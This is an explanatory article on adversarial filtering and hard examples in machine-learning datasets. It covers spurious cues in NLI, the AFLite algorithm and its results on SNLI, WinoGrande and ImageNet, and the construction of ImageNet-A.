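# Adversarial filters, hard examples and what they show about why classifiers fail

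## What an adversarial filter is and why examples are hard

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs by the animal they show, or film reviews by whether the critic liked the film. Classifiers often score well on test examples that resemble their training data but fail on inputs that people find easy. An adversarial filter collects such failures by running a trained model over a pool of examples, discarding the ones the model predicts easily and keeping the rest.

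The standard example is photographs of cows. Most of them also show grass, so a classifier can get nearly all of them right by detecting the grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial image-tagging service on such pictures. The service tagged a cow in an alpine pasture "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach were "No Person", "Water", "Beach", "Outdoors" and "Seashore". Suppose someone takes a thousand pictures labeled "cow" and removes every one that a grass-detecting classifier gets right. This removes the pasture scenes and leaves the cows on beaches, along with a few pictures of boats mislabeled as cows.

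A couple of tagged photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also measured the effect on pictures from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19% of new animal pictures wrong at cameras used in training and 41% wrong at cameras absent from training, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the two error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the new cameras, so the scenery around the animal probably doesn't fully explain the failures.

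### Selecting, altering and writing examples

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial filtering" in *SWAG* (2018), while building a set of multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. An adversarial filter selects examples by whether a given model fails on them, without changing the examples. The model used for the selection is the adversary model, and the examples left at the end form the filtered set. A hard example is one that a stated model, or group of models, gets wrong or predicts unreliably, though a different model may get it right.

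Zellers and colleagues also gave a formal account of what makes a whole dataset D adversarial for a model f. Train f on every example except one, test it on that one, repeat for all N examples and average the loss (the numerical penalty for a bad prediction):

I(D, f) = (1/N) · Σᵢ L(f₋ᵢ, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Here f₋ᵢ is the model trained without example i, which has input xᵢ and label yᵢ. If the expected average is high, D is adversarial for f. This is a demanding standard because the model trains on the rest of the filtered set and still learns nothing that carries over to the missing example. *HellaSwag* (2019), a follow-up to SWAG, contrasts such data, which stays hard however it is split into training and test sets, with earlier adversarial test sets, which came from a different distribution than the training data. Other filters use a weaker standard. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks,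 Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that already-trained networks misclassified. Nobody first retrained those networks on the filtered photographs.

In machine learning the word "adversarial" more often refers to altering an input. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to a natural example that makes a model give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, of which the network names only one correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) sets out a cheap recipe. For every pixel, work out which direction of change increases the model's error, then move the pixel a tiny fixed amount ε in that direction:

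η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the error the model is trained to reduce, θ stands for the model's parameters, and η is the pattern the attacker adds to the picture x, which has label y. The attacker has to make the resulting image, whereas the picture of a cow on a beach is an ordinary photograph, so a model that fails on it will fail in ordinary use.

Another way to obtain hard examples is to ask people to write them. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave crowd workers a passage and a target label and asked for a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. Workers got five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. The model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of all the sentences. When other people checked these, at least two confirmed the writer's label in about half the cases, or 9.5% of all the sentences. Writers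 can produce examples that exist in no dataset, whereas a filter can only choose from its pool and can't find a cow on a beach if the pool has none. But writers' habits also shape the examples they produce.

### Two tasks

Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. One is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails that at least three people are on the dock. It contradicts the hypothesis that the woman is not taking money for her sticks, and it leaves open whether she sells them to help provide for her family.

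The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 such pairs. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), annotators saw a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label, which kept the classes balanced and the sentences fairly simple. The Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI) extends this design to a broad range of spoken and written text, and its language is more varied.

The other task is object recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose most used version has 1,000 classes. Some classes are very similar, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Hendrycks and colleagues repeat an earlier observation that the test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups, and so are perhaps easier to classify than ordinary photographs. Misleading patterns in NLI probably come mainly from the habits of the paid writers who produced the hypotheses, whereas those in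 photographs often come from the world itself, such as cows standing on grass.

### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not what makes the label correct. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed how well such cues predict labels in NLI. They trained a simple text classifier, which treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. The correct label depends on whether the premise entails or contradicts the hypothesis, so the hypothesis alone doesn't determine it. The classifier still got 67.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it got 53.9% and 52.3% right, compared with about 35% for that baseline.

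To find the cues, they computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) · p(class)) ]

The value is high when a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are associated with contradiction, as is "cat", probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain adjectives and "because", and they are longer. Workers seem to have found quick ways to write a hypothesis for each label, such as negating the caption or adding a motive to it. The guidelines may have encouraged this, because their worked example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors" and had puppies running to catch a stick. No single word is very frequent, which suggests that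 workers had many such habits. None of these habits makes an individual example wrong, so a reader checking examples one at a time will not find the fault, which is in their distribution.

The hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline, a model trained from scratch and tested on only part of each input. High accuracy shows that the dataset can be solved, at least in part, in an unintended way. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that it can't. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, and it solved 15% of the examples that had looked free of cues. With "camera" as the extra word, the model correctly called "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in training captions that mention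 a camera tend to be smiling.

Gururangan and colleagues then used their classifier as, in effect, an adversarial filter. They put the test examples it got right into an Easy set and the rest into a Hard set, then scored three leading models on both. The best model scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part, and the other two showed a similar drop. Gururangan and colleagues were wary of filtering the training data this way. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailment examples, creating a new cue. Models also learn real facts from easy examples, such as that a dog is an animal.

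### From cue to shortcut

Gururangan's group concluded from the gap between Easy and Hard that NLI models rely heavily on the cues, which goes a little further than the evidence. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that rests on a spurious cue, and the presence of a cue in the data does not prove that a given model uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had already solved and rewrote the premises so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. One original premise had a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. The new premise had her riding the ox in the Sahara.

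A model that looked only at the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model further trained on the original SNLI, gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. With that large exception, the model used the premise most of the time, so a strong partial-input baseline is best treated as a warning to investigate further.

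An ordinary test set cannot show which rule a model has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. A model could classify these pictures equally well by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. New pictures with the same layout cannot show which rule it uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, their network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

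The pictures with moved shapes form an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its examples come from a different source than the training data, so the training data's spurious cues may not hold. Beery's unfamiliar cameras provide another such test. An out-of-distribution test doesn't require an adversary model, but its builder usually has a particular change in mind. A filter can find failures without a guess about which change will cause them, but it doesn't explain them.

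### Four reasons for failure

A model can fail on an example because it relies on a shortcut that gives the wrong answer there. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, then continued its training on a second batch of pictures. The first examples the network stopped classifying correctly included horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds, probably because it was relying on the background.

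Other examples are hard because they are rare in training. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite, an algorithm that repeatedly removes the most predictable examples from a dataset, to ImageNet. The monarch butterfly images that it kept included one of a cocoon. A cocoon lacks the orange wings that mark the class, so a model that has seen few cocoons can misclassify it even if no cue misleads the model.

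Some examples are difficult or ambiguous even for people. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 judgements on each of several thousand NLI examples. In one, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis says the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. On examples like this, the models they tested did barely better than random guessing, while on examples where people agreed, the models were close to perfect. An example can also be difficult without being ambiguous. A wildlife picture may be too dark to classify by itself, but it still has a right answer, which biologists work out from the neighbouring frames.

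Some examples are hard because their labels are wrong. Maini and colleagues found the sentence "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" labeled negative in SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, so a model that correctly classifies it as positive is marked wrong.

The categories overlap. One SNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, with the hypothesis that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, which became the official label, but 93 of the 100 later judges chose neutral. The item could be called mislabeled or ambiguous. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), a study of 450 MultiNLI items, lists "probabilistic enrichment" among its sources of disagreement. That seems to fit here, since some readers infer what is likely while others accept only what is certain. The beach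 cow also fits two categories, because it is rare and its rarity made grass a reliable cue for cows.

A filter cannot tell any of these apart. All it has to work with is the model's predictions and the recorded label, and the two disagree in the same way for a beach cow and for a boat filed under "cow". More elaborate measures of difficulty do not necessarily help, since Maini and colleagues point out that existing ones tend to give similar scores to rare, complex and mislabelled examples. Yet the remedies have little in common. A misleading shortcut calls for data that breaks the cue, and rarity for more examples of the rare kind. A wrong label needs correcting. For the parachute there may be no single answer to train towards at all. Somebody therefore has to establish the reason for each failure after the filter has run, and the work goes in this order:

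1. Choose a pool of examples and an adversary model.
2. Run the filter and keep the examples on which the model fails.
3. Check the labels of those examples, and correct or remove the bad ones.
4. Diagnose the failures that remain.
5. Train a model on the result, or use it to test models.

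## Filtering an existing dataset with AFLite

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", filters an existing dataset. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to remove giveaway patterns from a set of commonsense questions. Le Bras and colleagues then developed its theory and ran it on SNLI, MultiNLI, ImageNet and a question-answering dataset.

Like other filters, AFLite can be used without guessing the cue in advance. But it also removes some examples that are predictable for good reasons, which is much of why its results are hard to interpret.

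### The objective

Let D be the full dataset. Let Φ be a fixed set of features, meaning a procedure that turns each example into a list of numbers, and let M be a family of classifiers that read those numbers. In practice M is usually the linear classifiers, which multiply each number by a weight, add up the results and choose a class from the total. Le Bras and colleagues define the representation bias of a subset S, written R(Φ, S, M), as the best accuracy that classifiers in M can reach on held-out examples from S when they see only Φ. The aim is to find the subset of at least n examples on which this accuracy is lowest:

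minimise R(Φ, S, M) over all S ⊂ D with |S| ≥ n

The minimum size n is there because a handful of very odd examples would otherwise win.

R is high whenever the features predict the label, whether they encode the cow or the grass behind it, though the name "representation bias" suits only the second case. A dataset labelled by coin toss would do almost perfectly on the objective of minimizing R, since no classifier could beat chance on it. So a low R means that shortcuts based on Φ no longer work, but it doesn't mean that the remaining task is sensible.

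To put a number on R, draw a random held-out set T from S, train a classifier on everything else, record its accuracy on T, and average over all the ways of drawing T:

R = Σ_T q(T) · (1/|T|) · Σ_{i∈T} f_T(i)

Here q(T) is the probability of drawing T, and f_T(i) is 1 if the classifier trained without T gets example i right and 0 if it doesn't. The sum can just as well run over examples first and held-out sets second:

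R = Σ_{i∈S} p(i), where p(i) = Σ_{T∋i} q(T) · f_T(i) / |T|

Now suppose that every T has the same size and the same chance of being drawn. Example i then lands in T with probability |T|/|S|, the |T| terms cancel, and what remains is

p̃(i) = (1/|S|) · E[ f_T(i) | i ∈ T ]

The expectation on the right is the share of held-out predictions for example i that are correct, across classifiers trained on different random subsets. This share is the example's predictability score, and R is the average of the scores. (Le Bras and colleagues keep the factor 1/|S| in the formula and drop it in the algorithm, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Writing R this way splits one accuracy figure for the whole set into a separate contribution from each example, which the filter can use to rank the examples.

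The rearranged problem is still large. Each score is an average over an enormous number of possible held-out sets, though a few dozen random ones give a decent estimate. Choosing S is much harder. A dataset of only 100 examples has about 10²⁹ subsets of size 50, and the scores have to be recomputed for each subset because removing examples changes what the classifiers train on. Le Bras and colleagues call the exact solution AFOpt and treat it as infeasible to compute.

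Le Bras and colleagues use a greedy search, which is not guaranteed to come close to the optimum. It starts from the full dataset, removes the most predictable examples, computes new predictability scores for the rest, and repeats. AFLite removes the k highest-scoring examples in each round, but one could also remove a single example at a time or draw examples at random with probabilities proportional to their scores. A more careful search would also check how each possible removal changes the other scores. That would require retraining for every candidate, and Le Bras and colleagues found that AFLite worked well without it.

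### How the algorithm runs

1. Train a "warm-up" network on a small random part of the dataset, then set that part aside for good. For SNLI this was RoBERTa-large, the bigger version of RoBERTa, trained on 10% of the training set.
2. Run all the other examples through the network once and store the numbers in its final layer before the output. These stored embeddings are Φ, and they stay the same from here on.
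3. Split the current set at random into t training examples and a held-out remainder. Train a linear classifier on the t examples and record its predictions on the remainder. Do this for m different random splits.
4. Compute each example's predictability score.
5. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, skipping any that score below a threshold τ.
6. Go back to step 3, unless fewer than k examples reached τ or the set has shrunk to its minimum size n.

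The method is "lightweight" because the large network trains only once. Every later round trains linear classifiers on the stored embeddings, which takes little compute. Setting the warm-up examples aside is a sensible precaution, since a network can memorise its training data, and their embeddings might then reveal their labels.

A toy round shows how k and τ interact. Five examples each land in the held-out part four times, with τ = 0.75, k = 2 and n low enough not to matter.

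| Example | Correct predictions, round 1 | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | removed |
| B | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | removed |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| D | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Three examples reach the threshold in the first round, but k limits the round to two removals, so the filter removes A and B and keeps C. The classifiers are then retrained without A and B. Suppose C was predictable mainly because it resembled them, and its score drops to 0.50. No example now reaches 0.75, so the filter stops with C, D and E remaining. In the first round, 13 of the 20 predictions were correct, so the estimate of R was 65%. If D and E keep their scores, the final estimate is 33%.

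The filter keeps E whatever the reason for its score, because it has no rule for removing examples that are too unpredictable. With only two classes, a score of zero is a little suspicious. A classifier that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so one that is always wrong has probably learned something that points to the other label.

### A test with a planted cue

It is hard to check whether AFLite removes the cues from real data, because nobody has a complete list of them, so Le Bras and colleagues built datasets in which they planted the cue themselves. Each dataset has two classes of points on a plane, lying in concentric circles. A linear classifier can't solve the task from the coordinates, because no straight line separates an inner circle from an outer one. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel (RBF-SVM) can solve it, because it can draw curved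 boundaries. They then gave every point some extra features. For 75% of the points in each class, they drew these features from a distribution specific to that class, which revealed the answer. For the rest, the features were random noise.

With the planted features in place, a linear classifier (logistic regression) was 83.5% accurate on the dataset with the widest gap between the circles. After filtering, its accuracy was 50.7%, about chance, while the RBF-SVM's fell from 97.0% to 90.7%. On the other three datasets, which had narrower gaps, the linear classifier ended between 52% and 54%. The RBF-SVM lost more accuracy as the gap narrowed, falling from 83.8% to 70.7% at the narrowest. Part of that loss is expected, since the RBF-SVM had also been using the planted features.

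In the dataset with the widest gap, the researchers had flipped the labels of some of the points that carried the cue, and AFLite removed most of the flipped points. The researchers don't explain why. AFLite removes only points whose recorded labels its linear classifiers predict well, so the planted features most likely agreed with the flipped labels and made them easy to predict. If the features had agreed with the original labels instead, the classifiers would have mispredicted those points and AFLite would have kept them. The result is therefore not evidence that AFLite removes label noise in general.

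Unlike with real datasets, the linear adversary in this test could not use the true signal, so anything it predicted well, it predicted from the cue. On SNLI, the linear classifiers read features from a RoBERTa network already trained on the task. Those features presumably hold much real information about whether one sentence follows from another, as well as the cues. A high score there means that the example is easy for RoBERTa, but the reason is unclear.

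### The drop on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three different adversaries. They took features from RoBERTa, from its predecessor BERT, and from ESIM, an older network designed for inference, which they combined with GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. They trained and tested a range of models on each filtered version. They also drew a random subset of SNLI the same size as the RoBERTa-filtered version. The table gives the accuracies they reported, in per cent.

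| | Full SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (with ELMo word vectors) | 88.7 | 86.0 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Human annotators | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
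| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

RoBERTa's accuracy drops 30 points on the set filtered with its own features. Too little training data can't explain the drop, because RoBERTa still gets 88.3% when trained on the same number of examples chosen at random. Removing five sixths of SNLI at random lowers accuracy by about four points, so the dataset must be highly repetitive.

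Repeating the procedure also matters. Le Bras and colleagues tried using a single model to remove the most predictable examples in one pass, leaving a dataset of the same final size. RoBERTa then scored 72.1%, so one pass accounts for about two thirds of the drop. The remaining ten points or so come from averaging over many classifiers and retraining after each removal, because some examples are predictable only from patterns that become clear in a new round.

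The filter certainly removed some cues. Accuracy falls from 72.0% to 48.5% for a model that sees only the hypothesis, and from 54.5% to 41.9% for a cruder model that uses only the association between words and labels. The 48.5% is hard to interpret because filtering also unbalanced the labels. It left many more neutral examples than contradictions, so always guessing "neutral" would now be right more than a third of the time, and some of the model's remaining accuracy may come from this imbalance.

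The full model lost 30 points and the hypothesis-only model about 24, so Le Bras and colleagues suggest that AFLite may be catching a wider class of spurious cues than those visible in the hypothesis. But the full model would also lose more if the filter had removed examples that were easy because of a plain and legitimate link between the two sentences, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the drops alone.

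The published sample of examples shows some of both. AFLite removed "The cat is not catching a treat", which contradicts a sentence about a dog and contains two of the giveaway words that Gururangan's group had found. It also removed a pair in which a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand and the hypothesis is "A man smiles". A short, generic hypothesis is a known cue for entailment, but the inference is also easy. The examples it kept include one in which people are throwing tomatoes at each other, which entails that they are having a food fight. That inference takes some knowledge of the world, and it seems like the kind of example a filter should keep.

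### MultiNLI, QNLI and ImageNet

Results on MultiNLI are fairly similar to those on SNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy falls from 90.3% to 66.2% after filtering with its own features, and the accuracy of a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis falls from 60.3% to 44.4%.

The task in QNLI, the question-answering dataset, is to decide whether a given sentence contains the answer to a question. RoBERTa's accuracy falls from 93.7% to 77.7% after filtering, while that of a model given only the candidate sentence falls much less, from 63.9% to 59.4%. The filter therefore removed many examples that RoBERTa classified easily but did little to weaken the cue available in the sentence alone. Perhaps the predictable examples were mostly ones where the question and sentence share many words. A model needs both parts to use that cue, though the overlap is also a fair sign that the sentence is relevant.

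For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues used EfficientNet-B7, a leading image classifier at the time, as the adversary. They trained it from scratch on 20% of the training images and filtered the rest until 40% of ImageNet remained. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy was 84.4% on the full dataset and 63.5% on the filtered one. It was 78.8% on a random 40% of the images, so the smaller training set explains about 5.6 points of the 21-point drop. That is a larger share than on SNLI, which is consistent with ImageNet having 1,000 classes rather than three.

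Networks of a different design did no better. The accuracy of ResNet-152, from an older family that wasn't used to select the examples, dropped from 80.6% to 53.3%, and the smaller ResNets dropped further. This is an instance of transfer, where examples selected to be hard for one model are also hard for others. A more striking instance comes from SNLI, where filtering with the weak ESIM features still lowered the accuracy of the much stronger RoBERTa by 13.7 points. An adversary therefore doesn't need to match the models it will be used against.

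Le Bras and colleagues also compared the removed and retained pictures in two classes, monarch butterflies and chickadees. The retained pictures were more varied, with birds in unusual poses, and their EfficientNet-B7 features were less alike. Anyone can see the unusual poses by looking at the pictures. The feature comparison is weaker evidence because it uses features from the same type of network that did the filtering. AFLite tends to remove pictures with many near neighbours of their own class in feature space, since these are easy for a linear classifier, so the retained pictures will look scattered in that space largely because of how they were selected.

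### Choosing the settings

The choice of features has the clearest effect. In the SNLI table, each stronger adversary leaves fewer examples and lowers every full model's accuracy. The adversary may also affect how models compare with one another on the filtered set. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 adversary models to study this.

The threshold τ controls how much data AFLite removes. Le Bras and colleagues made two versions of SNLI with the same RoBERTa features. The milder version kept about a third of the data, and they used it to train models for out-of-distribution tests. For the benchmark, they lowered τ to remove more data, which left the 92,000 examples in the table. How heavily a dataset is filtered is therefore partly a choice, and RoBERTa's score of 62.6% on filtered SNLI applies to one value of τ. Discarding data can also lower performance. In *Getting Sick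 After Seeing a Doctor?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AFLite on a dataset about the order of events, and the trained model's overall score fell from 70.8 to 64.3.

AFLite removes k examples per round. With a small k, it recomputes the scores after fewer removals but needs more rounds. In the toy example, k = 3 would have removed C in the first round, even though its score was about to drop. Le Bras and colleagues set both k and the number of splits, m, according to the available computing power. More splits give more predictions per example, which makes the scores less noisy.

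A larger training size t usually makes the classifiers more accurate, which raises scores and leads to more removals. But it also leaves fewer examples in the held-out part, so each example receives fewer predictions per round.

Sakaguchi and colleagues used AFLite to filter WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. In one, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the reader must say who had less time to get ready for school. Writers produced the questions in pairs called twins, where changing one word (here "less" to "more") switches the answer. From about 53,000 validated questions, the researchers used 6,000 to fine-tune RoBERTa and then discarded them. They ran AFLite on the other 47,000 with t = 10,000, m = 64, k = 500 and τ = 0.75, which left 12,282 questions.

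The remaining set was still larger than the size floor of 10,000, so the threshold must have ended the process, after roughly 70 rounds and 4,500 linear classifiers. The settings also imply that the scores became less reliable as filtering went on. In the first round, each split trains on 10,000 questions and holds out 37,000, so a typical question gets about 50 predictions. Near the end, each split holds out only about 2,300 of 12,300 questions, and a typical question gets about 12 predictions. With so few, whether a borderline question scores above or below 0.75 depends to a fair extent on chance.

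To measure the effect, Sakaguchi and colleagues reduced each question's embedding to the single direction along which the embeddings vary most. They then compared the questions where the first candidate is right with those where the second is, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering and 2.51 for a random subset. Keeping only twins with similar word-to-label associations, an approach similar to the PMI analysis of SNLI, gave 2.42, while AFLite gave 0.12. So the difference between the two groups was not mainly in individual words, though this measure again uses the same embeddings as the filter.

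AFLite had detected a pattern of sentiment. In one removed pair, a monkey loves to play with the balls but ignores the blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. The positive word refers to the toys he loves, and the negative word to the ones he ignores. Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a bias because a model can match positive with positive without understanding the sentence. But it is hard to see how a person could answer without connecting "exciting" with "loved to play". Whether the pattern is a spurious cue or common sense depends on what the test is supposed to measure, which the algorithm cannot determine.

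The filter also weakened the safeguard that twins provide. The words that twins share can't favour either answer, but AFLite scores questions one at a time and may remove only one of a pair. About a third of the questions in the final set have lost their twin, so the words they shared with it can predict the answer again. Gururangan's group had been wary of filtering SNLI because of the same risk of creating a new cue. AFLite's repeated rounds offer some protection, since a new cue that becomes strong enough will raise scores and trigger further removals, but only if the stored embeddings capture it.

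### Why human accuracy fell as well

Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering with AFLite. Le Bras and colleagues computed it from the labels that five annotators had given each example in the original validation data. Accuracy fell less with weaker adversaries, to 82.3% with ESIM features and 80.3% with BERT features. If AFLite had removed only examples that were easy because of spurious cues, people should have done about as well on the filtered data as on the original, because they read both sentences and don't rely on "nobody" tending to go with contradiction.

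Human accuracy fell by ten points, much less than RoBERTa's thirty, but the share of human judgements that disagreed with the official label nearly doubled, from 11.9% to 22.2%. A judgement that disagreed with the label was therefore about twice as likely to survive the filter as one that agreed. AFLite had no information about the annotators, so it must have been selecting for something that makes examples hard for people too.

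Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that removing examples with spurious correlations could also remove genuinely easy ones, that this may be a limitation of any model-based filter, and that future methods might take human accuracy into account. The man who smiles behind his food stand is plausibly one of those easy examples. The other part of the explanation is that the filter keeps some examples with questionable labels. In one that they print, an older gentleman speaks at a podium and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". The official label is neutral, but many readers would call it an entailment. In another, a player kicks the ball towards the goal in a children's match, and the hypothesis has a player passing the ball. The label is contradiction, which is at best debatable. A model that gets these examples wrong may still interpret the sentences well.

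It is therefore wrong to claim that AFLite removes spurious cues from SNLI and leaves the task otherwise intact. The hypothesis-only results do indicate that the removed examples were richer in cues than the kept ones, and RoBERTa's original 92.6% overstated how well it would do without those cues. How much it overstated this is unclear. The model's accuracy dropped 20 points more than human accuracy did, but that difference doesn't measure the effect of shortcuts, because people and models may find different examples hard. The human accuracy of 77.8% isn't a ceiling for models either. On the full dataset RoBERTa beat the annotators by four points, presumably because it had learned to predict the official label, which is usually a majority vote, better than any single annotator does. Still, it scored fifteen points below them after filtering, and ambiguous examples alone seem unlikely to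 explain a reversal of that size.

WinoGrande may have avoided the worst of the problem by checking its questions before filtering them. Three further workers answered each question, and Sakaguchi and colleagues discarded it if most of them missed the intended answer or if they found the choice ambiguous. Almost a third of the questions failed this validation, which also screened out those that people could answer by simple word association. People got 94.0% of WinoGrande right, compared with 79.1% for the best model of the time. The tasks are too different for a clean comparison with SNLI, but a filter can't concentrate bad examples that have already been removed.

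## Filtering newly collected or generated examples

AFLite needs a large labelled dataset that already contains enough hard examples. Many test sets are too small for this, because a good classifier gets only a handful of their examples wrong, and none in some classes. Multiple-choice questions have no wrong answers to filter until somebody supplies them. In both cases the builder needs new examples, which may be photographs from the web, endings from a language model, or sentences that people write to defeat a particular classifier. Each source has its own peculiarities, and a filter can concentrate these as easily as real difficulty.

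### Photographs from the web

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from new photographs because the first round of filtering would have emptied some classes in the original ImageNet test set. They downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, a site where users upload and identify wildlife, and from the photo-sharing site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They treated users' labels and tags as provisional labels.

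"Natural Adversarial Examples" uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen so that any mistake among them would be glaring. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a much clearer fault than confusing two similar breeds of terrier. The paper leaves out classes whose appearance has changed since 2012, such as "iPod", classes that are often the background of a picture, such as "valley", and classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house".

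The adversary was a pair of ResNet-50 networks, a widely used design. Both had learned all 1,000 classes. One then received further training on the chosen 200, while for the other the researchers simply ignored the remaining 800 outputs. The selection went as follows:

1. Show each network ten different crops of a picture, and delete the picture if either network gets any crop right.
2. Delete it too if either network gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
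3. Keep at most 15 pictures of any one confusion, such as Persian cats mistaken for lynxes.
4. Pick out by hand the clear pictures that show only one of the classes.

Graduate students memorised the classes and spent several months on the manual work. Basart, who helped build the dataset, explains in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) that each picture had to contain a recognisable instance of its class and no instance of any other. Ordinary annotators would have struggled with the second condition because they would have had to keep several hundred classes in mind.

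The dragonfly class shows how much each step removes. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist. The network filter left 8,925, the cap on confusions reduced that to 1,452, and the students kept 80, about one in a thousand of the original pictures. If the cap applied to each pair of true and predicted classes, the networks must have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 other classes. Time was the main limit on the last step, and the students could have kept hundreds more, so the final count doesn't show how many of the shortlisted pictures were mislabelled or unclear.

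The finished ImageNet-A dataset has 7,500 pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues note that filters for text usually remove the easiest examples and keep the rest, while theirs keeps only the hardest and also discards those of middling difficulty. A model's accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't show how well it would classify wildlife photographs in general. The filter discarded 89% of the dragonflies, each because at least one network classified some crop correctly or gave the correct class a fair amount of confidence. The cap also changes the mix of errors, since a rare confusion can end up with as many examples as a common one.

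Some of ImageNet-A's difficulty may come from the change of source. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of pictures by the statistics of their features in a neural network, is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, but about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. iNaturalist and Flickr pictures probably differ from ImageNet's even before filtering. Measuring the distance for an unfiltered sample of the downloads would separate the effect of the source from that of the filter.

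People can still recognise the pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classified about 90% of them correctly, which suggests that most of the labels are right. A casual viewer would probably score lower, because these students knew the class list unusually well.

### Transfer to other networks

DenseNet-121, which differs in design from the network used to select the ImageNet-A images and played no part in the selection, classifies about 2% of them correctly. Two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, score 1.8% and 2.6%, and a newly trained ResNet-50 scores 2.2%. Random guessing would score 0.5%. On the usual ImageNet images of the same 200 classes, ordinary classifiers score at least 90%.

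The pictures are therefore hard for reasons beyond the quirks of the two networks used to select them. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast them with adversarial perturbations, most of which transfer only within one family of models. The natural explanation is that networks trained on the same photographs learn similar shortcuts, such as treating a wooden background as a sign of nails.

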